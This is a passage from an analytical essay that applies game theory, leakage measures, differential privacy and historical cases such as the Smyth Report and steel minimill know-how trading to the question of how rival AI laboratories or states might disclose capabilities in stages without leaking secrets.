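Unlike a bluffer in Dziuda and Gradwohl's model, which can't choose when its flaw appears, a bad partner in Watson's model can choose when to betray. This limits how fast the stakes can rise. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies a version in which a manager sets the stakes each round and a worker then cooperates or betrays.

Suppose that at stakes of 1, the worker gets 1 for each round he cooperates and 20 if he betrays the manager, which ends the relationship. He values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever at those stakes is worth only 10 to him, so he will betray her at some point. If he waits one round to do it, he gets 1 now plus 0.9 × 20 = 18 times the next round's stakes. That is better than getting 20 now if the next round's stakes are above 19/18, or about 1.056. The manager can therefore raise the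 stakes by at most about 5.6% a round without giving him a reason to wait, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 43 rounds.

Staged disclosure between rivals is likely to involve both kinds of bad partner. Flaws in a rival's evidence can expose a false claim to a matching capability, and the steps used to test that claim can be as large as the curve allows. If the rival has the capability but means to exploit what it sees, its evidence will be sound and only its conduct can give it away. To expose that kind of rival, the discloser would have to increase the value of its disclosures slowly enough that the rival doesn't find it worth waiting for the next one before exploiting what it has seen.

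Caution of this kind can also forgo gains that fuller trust would have brought. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, compare a game that offers several levels of trust with one that offers only full trust or none. In their baseline example, the sender gets 24 if she does not trust the receiver at all. If he defaults, she gets 20 at the lowest level of trust and nothing at the highest, so starting low protects her well. But if he honours her trust, the two together get 54 at the lowest level and 98 at the highest, so they give up 44 in each round she spends testing him at the lowest level. Having the cautious option never makes the sender worse off, but it can reduce the pair's combined payoff if the receiver is likely enough to be trustworthy that she would have trusted him fully without it. This is probably a bigger concern for allies than for rivals, who have less reason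 to expect good faith.

### If bluffers can fake the early evidence

Dziuda and Gradwohl assume that a bluffer cannot fabricate a genuine party's evidence. If a few bluffers can fake everything, small steps lose only some of their advantage. Suppose a fifth of bluffers can, and the rest still have F(N) = N and h(N) = N³. Full disclosure then leaks 1.2, because the second party can no longer be sure the first is genuine. Very small steps leak 0.8, a saving of 0.4, compared with 0.5 when nobody could fake anything.

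Gradual disclosure works much less well if every bluffer can fake the early evidence. Suppose all bluffers can produce a convincing first half, and their flaws are spread evenly over the second. Very small steps then leak about 0.94, losing nearly all of their advantage over full disclosure. The best schedule opens with one party showing three-quarters of its evidence at once, and it still leaks about 0.89. Small opening steps leak secrets here without proving anything. A discloser should therefore start with a disclosure that goes well beyond what a bluffer could fake, or start with different evidence.

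This could easily happen with AI. The evidence that gives away the least, such as a score on a public test or an edited video of a system at work, is often among the easiest to fake or to select from many attempts. A discloser that ranks its evidence only by how little it gives away may therefore end up with close to the worst order.

Starting small doesn't always depend on hard evidence. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), cited by Hua and Watson, studied repeated communication by mere assertion. They found that when the two sides' interests conflict strongly, starting small is the only arrangement that can hold in equilibrium. Dziuda and Gradwohl's formula doesn't apply to this case, because mere assertion has no flaw for the receiver to find.

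### If bluffers also have secrets

In the basic model, a bluffer's evidence is worthless, so the bluffer has nothing to lose and keeps going until its flaw appears. In one of Dziuda and Gradwohl's examples, a criminal sounds out a possible accomplice who may be an undercover police officer. The officer can talk for as long as the criminal will. A state with no real capability that only wants to learn from its rival would be in a similar position to the officer.

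But a laboratory that exaggerates may have a weaker system and some real secrets. Dziuda and Gradwohl show that if revealing information also harms bluffers, full disclosure is never best, whatever the shape of the curve. Small steps can then deter bluffers from taking part.

Suppose each side gives the other a 50% chance of being genuine, each side's full evidence is worth 1, and whatever one party loses by a disclosure, the other gains. The first party shows evidence worth 1/3, the second answers with evidence worth 2/3, and then each shows the rest. A bluffer going first would give up 1/3 for a 50% chance of receiving 2/3, so it would gain nothing on average. A bluffer going second would already have received 1/3 and would have to give up 2/3 to get the remaining 2/3, so neither bluffer has a reason to disclose anything. A genuine first party therefore risks only 1/3 instead of 1, and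 with ten rounds the risk falls to about 0.11.

The first party has less reason to scare bluffers away if it wants their secrets. Small steps are also slow. Once both parties have shown that they are genuine, they would like to save time by exchanging everything else at once. But a bluffer who expected that would have a reason to make the small early disclosures and wait for the large exchange. Small steps therefore keep bluffers out only if the genuine parties are patient enough to keep taking them after they have stopped suspecting each other.

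### If cooperation does not follow automatically

In the model, the project goes ahead as soon as two genuine parties have shown everything. This assumption is reasonable for two researchers writing a paper together, who have little left to decide once they have shared all their ideas. But rival governments could exchange all their evidence and still fail to agree on anything. If they expected that, the last party to disclose would have nothing to gain by finishing, and the exchange would unravel.

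Unusually, the danger in the model is that a genuine party will reveal its secrets to a bluffer, whereas a genuine partner's cooperation makes up for revealing everything to it. Without a joint project, a capable rival is probably more dangerous than a bluffer because it can make better use of what it learns. No schedule in the model protects a genuine party's secrets from a genuine partner, because the two always end up revealing everything.

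A discloser that only wants to be believed might do better to stop early. Dziuda and Gradwohl consider partners who can commit before they have seen all the evidence, such as two firms planning a merger. They find that the firms will still show each other everything first if merging with the wrong partner would hurt them more than leaking their secrets. A state deciding whether to attack may not need that much certainty. If an 80% belief that the attack would fail is enough to deter it, the first table suggests that the discloser could show three-quarters of its evidence and keep the rest. It would then suffer 0.42 of the harm from showing everything if h(N) = N³, but 0.87 if h(N) = √N, so in the second case stopping early would prevent little of the harm. A quarter of all bluffers could also have shown that much without a visible flaw, so a receiver that needed more than 80% certainty would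 still have to see the part of the evidence that the discloser most wanted to keep.

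## How leakage adds up over many disclosures

The harm curves in these examples, such as h(N) = N³, are assumptions. A real discloser has to estimate what each piece of evidence gives away and add it to what the rival already knows. States with nuclear weapons face the same problem. A treaty to dismantle warheads needs inspectors who can tell a real warhead from a fake one, but an inspector who measures a warhead may learn how to copy or counter it. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, write that this worry has kept such inspections out of practical use for more than fifty years, and they propose a way to measure how much an inspector learns.

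### What an inspector learns from each measurement

Their measure compares the probability the inspector gives to the truth before and after a measurement, counting each doubling as one bit. Suppose the inspector thinks a warhead is equally likely to have any of eight designs. If a measurement raises the probability of the true design from 12.5% to 50%, she has learned two bits. If it misleads her and lowers that probability to 6.25%, she has learned minus one bit.

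Entropy, the more usual measure, tracks how much more certain the inspector becomes, even if she is certain of something false. Macdonald and Kemp simulated 10,000 warheads whose readings the owner had scrambled with a secret key. After 100 measurements, the inspectors had settled on estimates that were off by 9.5 on average, for a property with a true mean of 40. Measured by entropy, they had learned steadily more, but by the new measure almost all of them knew less than when they started. The new measure suits a discloser better because a rival that becomes sure of the wrong method hasn't gained anything useful.

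On average, an inspector's learning has two parts:

average learning = I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X))

Here Θ is the hidden property and X is the reading. Macdonald and Kemp call the first part natural learning, which is the information a reading carries about the property for someone who already knows how common each value is. The second part, corrective learning, measures how far the actual readings differ from the ones the inspector expected.

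Suppose half of a state's warheads have design A and half have design B, and a measurement shows which design a warhead has. An inspector who knows about the even split learns one bit. An inspector who thought that 90% had design A learns 1.74 bits on average. The extra 0.74 bits come from correcting her mistake about the split.

The owner can calculate natural learning without knowing anything about the inspector, and the inspector will learn at least that much on average. Corrective learning depends on what the inspector believed beforehand, which the owner can only guess, and it has no general upper limit.

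Natural learning exists only because warheads differ from one another. An AI laboratory's training method is a single fixed thing, like the average of some property across an arsenal, and the formula gives zero natural learning about such things. Anything a rival learns about the method therefore comes from correcting its own beliefs, so the laboratory can't calculate a useful lower limit on the leak without estimating what the rival already knows.

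An inspector learns less from each repeated measurement. If a warhead is equally likely to have either of two designs, and a test identifies the right one 80% of the time, an inspector who knows these odds learns on average 0.28 bits from the first test, 0.18 from the second and 0.13 from the third. However many tests she runs on that warhead, she cannot learn more than one bit about which design it has. A laboratory that repeats a demonstration should likewise reveal less the second time.

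### Why the last piece can do the most harm

The decline depends on each test measuring the same thing. Suppose a laboratory announces that it trained its new model with ten times as much computing power as its previous one, and later publishes how much the previous model used. A rival cannot work out how much the new model used from either statement alone, but can calculate the exact amount from both.

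American national security lawyers call this the mosaic theory. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) describes it as the idea that items of little or no use separately can gain significance when someone combines them. According to an appeals court opinion by Judge Williams, the FBI's director in 1982 described a test of the idea, called Operation Mosaic, which concerned seemingly innocuous information that the government had released under a public records law.

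Harm can accelerate even when a rival learns less from each disclosure than from the one before. As in the earlier example, seven hints that each double the odds would raise the rival's belief in the right method from 1% to 56%. The rival learns nearly twice as much from the first hint (0.99 bits) as from the seventh (0.52 bits). But if it would start building only once it thought the method more likely than not to work, the seventh hint causes all the harm, because the first six leave its belief at 39%.

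Leakage adds up similarly for a method with several necessary steps. Suppose there are ten steps, and the rival has an even chance of finding each missing one within a year. If the laboratory discloses nothing, the rival has about a 0.1% chance of completing the method that year. Each disclosed step doubles this chance, so the first disclosure adds about 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 50, whatever order the steps are disclosed in.

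Missing steps hinder a stronger rival less. If it had a 90% chance of finding each of the ten steps on its own, it would have a 35% chance of completing the method without any disclosures, and the tenth disclosure would add only 10 percentage points. The discloser may also misjudge how much the rival has. If spies have already supplied nine steps, a single official disclosure of the remaining step completes the method.

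AI can fill in what a disclosure leaves out. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's record of AI models that anyone can download, includes an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A laboratory that judges a disclosure by what human experts could do with it may therefore underestimate the leak.

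Macdonald and Kemp's measure can take some of this into account. They suggest that the owner weight each property by its importance, and the weights can change as the inspector learns more. The owner would probably keep the weights secret, because a list of what matters most is sensitive too.

The mosaic theory is also easy to abuse. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen thinks the theory is essentially valid but that agencies have applied it in ways nobody could refute. If any fragment might complete the picture, the theory is a reason to disclose nothing. A discloser who uses it has to say what the other pieces are and which rivals could plausibly have them.

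### A budget for leaks

Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics about a group of people while protecting each individual. The publisher adds random noise to every statistic, and a number called ε limits how much each one can reveal. If two possible databases differ in one person's record and ε is 0.1, each statistic can change a reader's odds that the real database is one rather than the other by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105.

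In most applications people query the same database many times, as *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) points out, and the protection weakens with each query. Under the simple composition rule, the values of ε add up, so 100 answers at 0.1 use up a budget of 10. There is also an advanced rule, which *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives as:

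total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Here k is the number of answers, and δ is roughly the chance that the limit fails. The first term allows for an unlucky run of revealing answers, and the second for the answers' average tendency to point towards the true database. With 100 answers at 0.1 each and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, for a total of about 6.3. This is lower than the simple sum of 10 because some noisy answers point towards the wrong database and partly cancel the others.

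The advanced rule helps only in a long series, because with these values of ε and δ the simple rule gives a lower total for up to 34 answers. For ten answers, the simple rule gives 1 and the advanced rule gives about 1.8. The simple rule is therefore the better choice for a discloser that plans only a handful of demonstrations. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) works out exactly how much privacy can degrade, which gives a tighter limit than the advanced rule.

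Even 6.3 is a large leak. It allows the odds to change by a factor of about 550, enough to raise a reader's belief from 1% to about 85%. A budget of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000. The rules do suit staged disclosure in one way, because they still hold if the reader chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

The guarantee of differential privacy doesn't carry over directly to AI methods. It hides any single record in a database while revealing the general pattern, and a laboratory's secret is more like the pattern than a record. If a demonstration were almost equally likely to succeed with or without the secret method, it would leak very little about the method, but it would also be weak evidence of a capability that depends on it.

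A leakage budget makes more sense if it limits how much a rival learns about which of two methods, both able to produce the capability, is being used. Suppose a demonstration succeeds 80% of the time with method A, 78% of the time with method B, and 40% of the time for a bluffer. A success roughly doubles the odds that the claim is true, but either result changes the odds between A and B by a factor of at most 1.1. Seven independent successes would multiply the odds that the claim is true by more than 100, and the odds of A over B by only about 1.2.

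The laboratory would have trouble finding these numbers. A statistician can prove that the limit holds because she chooses the noise, but a laboratory would have to guess how every plausible method would perform, and a video or a technical answer could reveal a detail the laboratory had not considered. The budget also measures all changes in odds the same way, however useful they are to a rival, so it would not capture the extra harm of revealing the last step the rival needs.

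Laboratories could still use the accounting method by keeping one running total of leakage from all disclosures, including those to allies who might pass them on, and setting a limit before they start. They could not reset the total later, because rivals don't forget what they have learned, although a secret loses value as rivals catch up.

### Learning that something is possible

So far, we have not counted the fact that the claim is true as leakage, but that fact can also help a rival. Suppose a research programme would cost the rival 10 and bring it 30 if the capability turned out to be achievable. If the rival thinks there is a 20% chance of this, it expects to get back 6, so it doesn't start. Once it thinks the chance is better than one in three, it starts. The discloser can't prevent this by withholding details or taking smaller steps, because its disclosures are meant to raise the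 rival's estimate of that chance.

The atomic bomb is a well-documented case. On 12 August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States released the Smyth Report, which the Nuclear Museum describes as the government's official history of the bomb's development. Its author, the physicist Henry Smyth, later argued that the most important disclosure had come before his report. Smyth (1962), in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, wrote that by 1940 scientists around the world knew the basic principles, including those of every process later used to separate uranium, but not whether they would lead to a practical weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that they did, which Smyth called "the great disclosure". After that, he thought, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could build a bomb eventually.

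Smyth's report left out details that would have been very valuable to bomb builders, such as the barriers used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge and how xenon had nearly stopped plutonium production at Hanford. But the first edition gave away part of the Hanford secret by mentioning an unforeseen "poisoning" effect that had almost prevented the reactors from operating. The next edition omitted that sentence, but the Russian translation included it word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet expert had gone through the report in great detail. A rival that compares two versions of a document can see what was removed and infer that it was sensitive.

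General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, worried more about such details than about the big picture, which he thought others could easily learn from newspapers. Some critics thought the big picture was more useful because it showed which ways of producing bomb material had worked, and anyone who tried one of them would discover the details in the process. If the critics were right, much of the harm came early, as it does when h(N) = √N.

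The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, almost four years earlier than American intelligence had expected. It is hard to tell how much knowing that a bomb was possible sped up its work, because the Soviet Union also had spies in the American project. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies may have saved Soviet scientists about two years.

Smyth thought nobody could separate these effects, but guessed that neither publication nor spying mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain of success. He noted that the Soviet Union developed a hydrogen bomb very quickly, although the United States had released no official information about one. This comparison doesn't rule out help from spies, and Smyth had an interest in defending his own report. Still, it suggests that withholding the report would have delayed the Soviet Union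 less than critics hoped.

### How quickly rivals match AI capabilities

There is more recent evidence from AI, where several organizations measure how long it takes for one laboratory's capability to appear elsewhere. They mostly compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI has done this for general ability and for particular skills. So have two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

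| Source | Published | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

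These lags are short, but they don't isolate the effect of seeing that something is possible. Other laboratories were already working on the same abilities and might have reached them anyway. They may also have learned from published research or by training on the leading models' answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that one security firm suspected GLM-5.2 of such training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that such copying is not the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up.

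*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. The 81% is calculated from the assumed lag and the assumption that the follower would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, rather than measured. In the model, catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows.

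Past lags may also be a poor guide to large advances. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an early indication from a Chinese model released that July. In tests on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

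The next month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) placed close to American models. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six- or seven-month lag suggests a wider gap. Counted back from August, that lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before the jump.

Even rough figures like these can help a discloser plan. If a rival would match the capability in seven months anyway, a leak can save it at most seven months, and many leaks will save it much less. But seven months may be too short for a cautious schedule. In the earlier example of a bad partner who could wait, raising the stakes tenfold without giving him a reason to wait took about 43 rounds. At one round a month, that is more than three and a half years, and the rival would probably have built its own system long before then.

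### When more evidence stops persuading

Further disclosures can keep leaking secrets after they have stopped adding credibility. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro seemed to be about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included some that were not public, and put the gap at eight months. *How far behind are open models?* shows a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. If public scores overstate a model's ability, perhaps because similar questions were in its training data, publishing ten more will mostly repeat the same error.

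The standard measure of this is the correlation ρ between the errors of different tests. If the tests are equally reliable, n of them provide only as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten tests provide as much evidence as about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of tests provides more than two would. If one test would double the odds that a claim is true, a thousand tests with this correlation would at most quadruple them, raising a belief of 1% to about 4%. Seven independent tests would raise it to 56%.

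Leakage may not level off in the same way. Suppose a laboratory gives a rival ten software flaws of the same kind to prove that its system can find them. If the rival suspects that a single lucky trick found them all, it will learn little about the system after the first flaw, but it can repair or exploit all ten. Each further flaw therefore does less to distinguish the laboratory from one that is bluffing, relative to the harm it causes, and the laboratory would do better to switch to a different kind of evidence.

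Evidence can also become weaker over time. UK AISI and CAISI use a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Four closed models had completed it before Kimi K3 did so in one of its ten attempts. The best models succeed six or seven times out of ten, so a high success rate is still informative, but a single success no longer shows that a laboratory is ahead. If a discloser saves its best demonstration for a later round, its rivals may be able to match it by then.

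## When rivals trade disclosures: theory and laboratory experiments

A discloser that can't get money or concessions for its evidence may be able to get a disclosure in return. Competing firms already exchange secrets this way. In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein published a model of when such an exchange can last, even though each firm wants to know more than the other. *When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) applies the model to partners of unequal strength and tests it in a laboratory.

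### Why a competitor might answer honestly

In Stein's model, two firms take turns having ideas. The first firm has an idea and either shares it or keeps it secret. If it shares, the second firm has a probability p of finding an idea that builds on the first. If it finds one, it faces the same choice. The exchange ends when a firm has no new idea or keeps one secret.

Each idea lowers the cost of a product that both firms sell. Costs start at 1, which is also the most a customer will pay, and each idea multiplies them by β, a number below 1. With β = 0.9, the first idea saves 0.1 and the second saves 0.09, so each idea saves 90% as much as the one before. The firms compete for a fraction θ of their customers. A firm earns its full saving on each customer it has to itself, but on each contested customer it earns only the amount by which its cost is below its rival's.

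Suppose p = 0.8, β = 0.9 and θ = 0.4. A firm that keeps the first idea earns 0.10, of which 0.04 comes from contested customers. If it shares the idea it loses the 0.04, but if both firms always share, four more ideas follow on average. Its expected saving rises to about 0.36, and it earns this on 60% of its customers, for a total of 0.21, about twice what it earns by keeping the idea.

The general condition is short. The next idea arrives with probability p and is worth β times the current one, so on average it adds pβ times the current idea's value. The one after that adds (pβ)², and all future ideas together add pβ/(1 − pβ). A firm that shares earns this on a fraction 1 − θ of its customers and gives up the current idea's value on the other θ. It should share if:

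(1 − θ) × pβ/(1 − pβ) ≥ θ, which simplifies to pβ ≥ θ

In the example, 0.72 is well above 0.4. The condition stays the same as the exchange continues, because later ideas are worth less and the advantage from withholding them also shrinks.

All this depends on the second firm needing the first firm's idea. Suppose the second firm would find its next idea with probability 0.8 whatever it heard. The first firm could then pass on a worthless idea, keep its advantage and still receive a real idea in return. Firms in the model can't recognize a fake until the exchange is over, so they can't punish one in time. Each would do best to fake, and honest exchange would collapse. When each idea builds on the last, a firm that passes on a fake stops its rival from finding the next idea and loses all the ideas it would have received in return, so it has a reason to be honest even without a court.

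Rival AI laboratories probably fall in between, since they learn from each other but also make progress on their own. The better a rival can do without help, the less a laboratory loses by misleading it.

Even if pβ is above θ, the firms may share nothing, because a firm that expects nothing back loses by sharing. *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2019) extends the model to a rival that shares only some of its ideas. Under its formula, with p = 0.8, β = 0.9 and θ = 0.4, a firm should share if it expects the rival to share at least 42% of its new ideas. This threshold rises to 74% when θ is 0.6 and 95% when θ is 0.7. When θ is above 0.72, the firm should not share even if it expects the rival to share every new idea.

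### When one side is ahead

Starting an exchange is harder for a firm that is several ideas ahead. In the model it has to reveal its whole lead at once, because its latest idea contains all the earlier ones. It gives up the advantage of k ideas, but a larger lead does not bring more new ideas in return. Ganglmair and Holcomb show that a leader who trusts the other side should start only if k is no greater than:

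k* = log[θ(1 − βp) / ((1 − β)p + θ(1 − p))] / log β

With p = 0.8, β = 0.9 and θ = 0.4, the expression in square brackets is 0.112/0.16 = 0.7, and log 0.7 / log 0.9 is about 3.39. A leader should therefore give up a lead of three ideas but not a lead of four:

| Leader's lead | Earnings if it stays silent | Expected earnings if it shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 idea | 0.100 | 0.214 |
| 2 ideas | 0.190 | 0.253 |
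| 3 ideas | 0.271 | 0.288 |
| 4 ideas | 0.344 | 0.319 |

The largest lead worth giving up shrinks quickly as competition increases, from seven ideas when θ is 0.2 to two when θ is 0.5 and one when θ is 0.6. Once the leader has shared, the two firms are level, and whether they continue depends only on pβ and θ. A large lead should therefore prevent some exchanges but not shorten those that start.

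### What people did in the laboratory

Ganglmair and colleagues had 100 students at the University of Texas at Dallas play fund managers who could exchange investment ideas. They set β at 0.75 and θ at 0.375, and gave each player either a 50% or a 90% chance of finding a new idea. Both players knew these chances. Before each decision, the researchers asked the player how likely the partner was to share the next idea.

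When both players had a 90% chance, 89% of first players shared their first idea. When both had a 50% chance, sharing only just broke even in theory, and 59% shared. The partner's ability mattered more than the player's own. When only the partner had the higher chance, 81% shared, compared with 63% when only the player did.

Players' beliefs about whether their partner would share mattered more than the partner's ability. Players were 5.6 percentage points more likely to share for each 10-point rise in their belief that the partner would share, compared with 3.5 points for a 10-point rise in the partner's ability. The model had predicted that whichever of the two was lower would matter more, but beliefs had the larger effect throughout. The two effects are not fully comparable, because the experimenters set the abilities but only asked players about their beliefs. Players who already meant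 to share may have assumed that others would too.

Bad experiences carried over to new partners. Players were 8 percentage points less likely to share their first idea if an earlier partner had withheld one, and 26 percentage points less likely if they had withheld one themselves. Some of the second effect probably comes from lasting differences between people.

Ganglmair and Holcomb used the same game to study unequal starts, with 118 students and a 90% chance of a new idea for everyone. With these numbers the theoretical limit is a lead of 2.67 ideas, so a leader should give up a lead of two but not three. They compared leaders who held the same number of ideas but faced partners with different numbers:

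| Leader's ideas | Partner's ideas | Lead | Leaders who started the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 79.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 94.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 64.4% |

Increasing the lead from one to two made no difference to sharing, but increasing it from one to three reduced sharing by 30 points. The direction of the drop fits the theory, but its size is less certain. Each version of the game was run in only one session, with two separate groups of players, and the most cautious statistical test gives a p-value of 0.056. Sharing also differed by 15 points between the two versions with a lead of one, although the theory predicts the same choice in both. Some of the 30-point drop may therefore be due to differences between the players in each session.

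The theory also predicts that nobody should give up a lead of three, yet almost two-thirds of leaders did. They had little to lose. Under the experiment's payoff formula, a leader could guarantee $1.68 by staying silent, and could expect $1.58 by sharing with a partner who always shared back. If the partner shared nothing back, the leader still got $1.05. Even so, leaders whom the statistical analysis classed as generally reluctant to share started sharing only 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for the rest.

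Once an exchange had started, the size of the original lead did not predict who would break it off. Among leaders with three ideas, the second-round results rule out a difference of more than about six points between large and small leads. Most reluctant leaders had dropped out by then, which could have hidden an effect, but Ganglmair and Holcomb found none after adjusting for this. They conclude that partners need help with the first move but no special arrangements afterwards.

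This conclusion is hard to apply to rival states, because in the experiment the first disclosure eliminated the lead. A government that reveals one piece of evidence will usually still be ahead, and it faces a similar decision about the next piece. Its rival may also not give it much credit for disclosing. Partners in the experiment were more likely to respond if the leader brought more ideas, but not if the leader had given up a larger advantage. The participants were anonymous and could not talk, so a government that explained what it had given up might get a better response.

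### What repetition adds

Players in these experiments changed partners after each exchange. Guido, Derex and Romaniuc (2024), in *Network Connectivity and Repeated Interactions in an Information Sharing Dilemma*, tested whether keeping the same partners leads to more sharing. They put 300 students in France into networks of 15 to play 30 rounds of a game about finding treatments for a virus. In each round, a player had a 40% chance of finding a bonus that raised all of that player's later scores. The player could then share it with every contact or with none. Sharing could lower a player's own pay because pay depended partly on rank, with each place in the ranking worth 4% of the player's final score.

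With two contacts, players shared 81% of their bonuses if the contacts stayed the same and 68% if they changed every round. With four contacts, the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. All the groups shared at similar rates in the first round, so players with four contacts don't seem to have started out more pessimistic.

One likely explanation is that players couldn't punish a single contact for not sharing. They saw how many contacts had shared but not which ones, and a player who stopped sharing stopped with all of them. Two governments exchanging evidence in private would avoid this problem, but a government that publishes its evidence cannot withhold the next publication from only the rival that gave nothing back.

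In all three experiments, players could withhold a discovery but could not share a false one. The experiments therefore provide evidence about when people share, but do not test the part of Stein's model that explains why competitors would be honest.

### What steelmakers trade and what they keep

Real competitors exchange know-how without contracts. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, firms that make steel from scrap. Ten of the firms routinely traded know-how with others, including some direct rivals, and a few even trained competitors' workers at no charge. They didn't keep a tally of these exchanges but expected a fair return. One firm explained, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows". The eleventh firm, Quanex, allowed no plant visits and said it had nothing to learn from the others. Von Hippel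 had added it to his sample because managers elsewhere told him it was unusual.

He explains the trading with a simple comparison. R is what a piece of know-how is worth to a firm if its rival has it too, and ΔR is the extra value of keeping it from the rival. Two firms with one secret each get 2R if they trade and R + ΔR if they don't, so trading is better if R is greater than ΔR. If R is 3 and ΔR is 1, each firm gets 6 by trading and 4 by not trading. If the values are reversed, each gets 2 by trading and 4 by not trading. In the first case, a firm could get 7 by taking the other's secret and giving nothing, so it still needs a reason not to cheat, such as the hope of further trades.

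The engineers mostly followed this logic. They traded small improvements that a competent rival could have worked out in time, and held back anything vital. They also made mistakes. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because no other minimill could roll a certain shape. It lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

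A larger survey supports this account. For *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, Schrader (1990) surveyed technical managers in the American minimill and specialty steel industry. Of the 294 who gave usable answers, 83% had given technical information to someone at another steel firm in the past year. Schrader also compared 119 requests that managers had granted with 85 they had refused. Managers were more likely to help people who knew a lot and seemed likely to return the favour. They were less likely to help direct competitors, or to give away information that was important to their own firm or hard to find elsewhere. Even so, about 29% of the granted requests came from firms that were probably competitors.

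In Stein's model, honest exchange collapses when rivals could develop the know-how alone. Steel engineers traded such know-how anyway, probably because a fake soon came to light. An engineer who gets advice about a furnace tries it at once, and if it is useless he stops helping whoever gave it. Rival governments could check some disclosures just as fast, such as a flaw in a widely used program. But a government given a false hint about how to train a better AI model might work on it for months before noticing.

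The exchange of information among steelmakers is a less encouraging example for a government that wants to convince a rival it has a major capability. Competitors trade information most readily when it matters least to their competition, and such disclosures may do little to show who is ahead.

### When a lead may be decisive

If a lead in AI would let one state dictate terms to the other, each cares almost entirely about being ahead, and θ is close to 1. Since p and β are below 1, Stein's condition must fail if θ is close enough to 1. At θ = 0.95, for example, exchange fails even if each side has a 97% chance of finding the next idea and each idea keeps 97% of the last one's value. The experiments on Stein's game described above all used a θ of 0.375, and a player who misjudged a partner lost less than a dollar. The high rates of sharing in those experiments are therefore weak evidence about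 what governments would do in such a race.

Stein's model has no last idea. If both sides knew that the tenth idea would settle the race, whoever found it would keep it. Their rival would then have no reason to share the ninth, and so on back to the first, as with the sales described earlier. People don't always reason this way. Ganglmair and colleagues cite experiments with a known last round, in which theory predicts that the first player will stop immediately, but only 0.7% to 3.9% of games ended at the first move. Governments have more at stake and more time to think, so they may be less willing to risk continuing.

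Competition can also be less intense on some subjects than on others. Von Hippel notes that chemical companies gain from sharing information about hazards such as dioxin. Similarly, two governments racing to build cyberweapons might both gain from knowing how to keep an AI system under control, and could trade disclosures about that. But the intensity of competition can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel that they normally exchanged know-how freely, but stopped when a large government contract was coming up and started again after someone won it. If governments behaved the same way, they would stop disclosing when one of them seemed close to a decisive lead, which is when a misjudgement would be most dangerous.

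Ganglmair and Holcomb suggest pilot projects and phased disclosure to get a reluctant leader to start disclosing, but they did not test either. In Stein's model, phasing would not help a leader whose lead is too valuable to share. With a lead of four ideas in the example above, the leader earns 0.344 by staying silent and 0.319 by disclosing everything, however many instalments it uses.

Revealing ideas in small steps might help a leader who doubts that its rival will reciprocate. A leader that is three ideas ahead loses 0.108 if it reveals all three to a rival that gives nothing back, but 0.04 if it first reveals only one. If the rival either always shares or never does, the leader needs to be about 87% sure that the rival will share before revealing all three at once, so a low-risk way to test the rival would be valuable.

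The rival's first answers may be a weak test of its willingness to share, however. A rival that has seen one of the leader's three ideas can at best come up with the second, which the leader already has. Sharing it gives up nothing, so even a rival that planned to keep its first original discovery secret would share it. The leader would learn more by asking for evidence from a field in which the rival is ahead, where an honest answer would give away some of the rival's lead.

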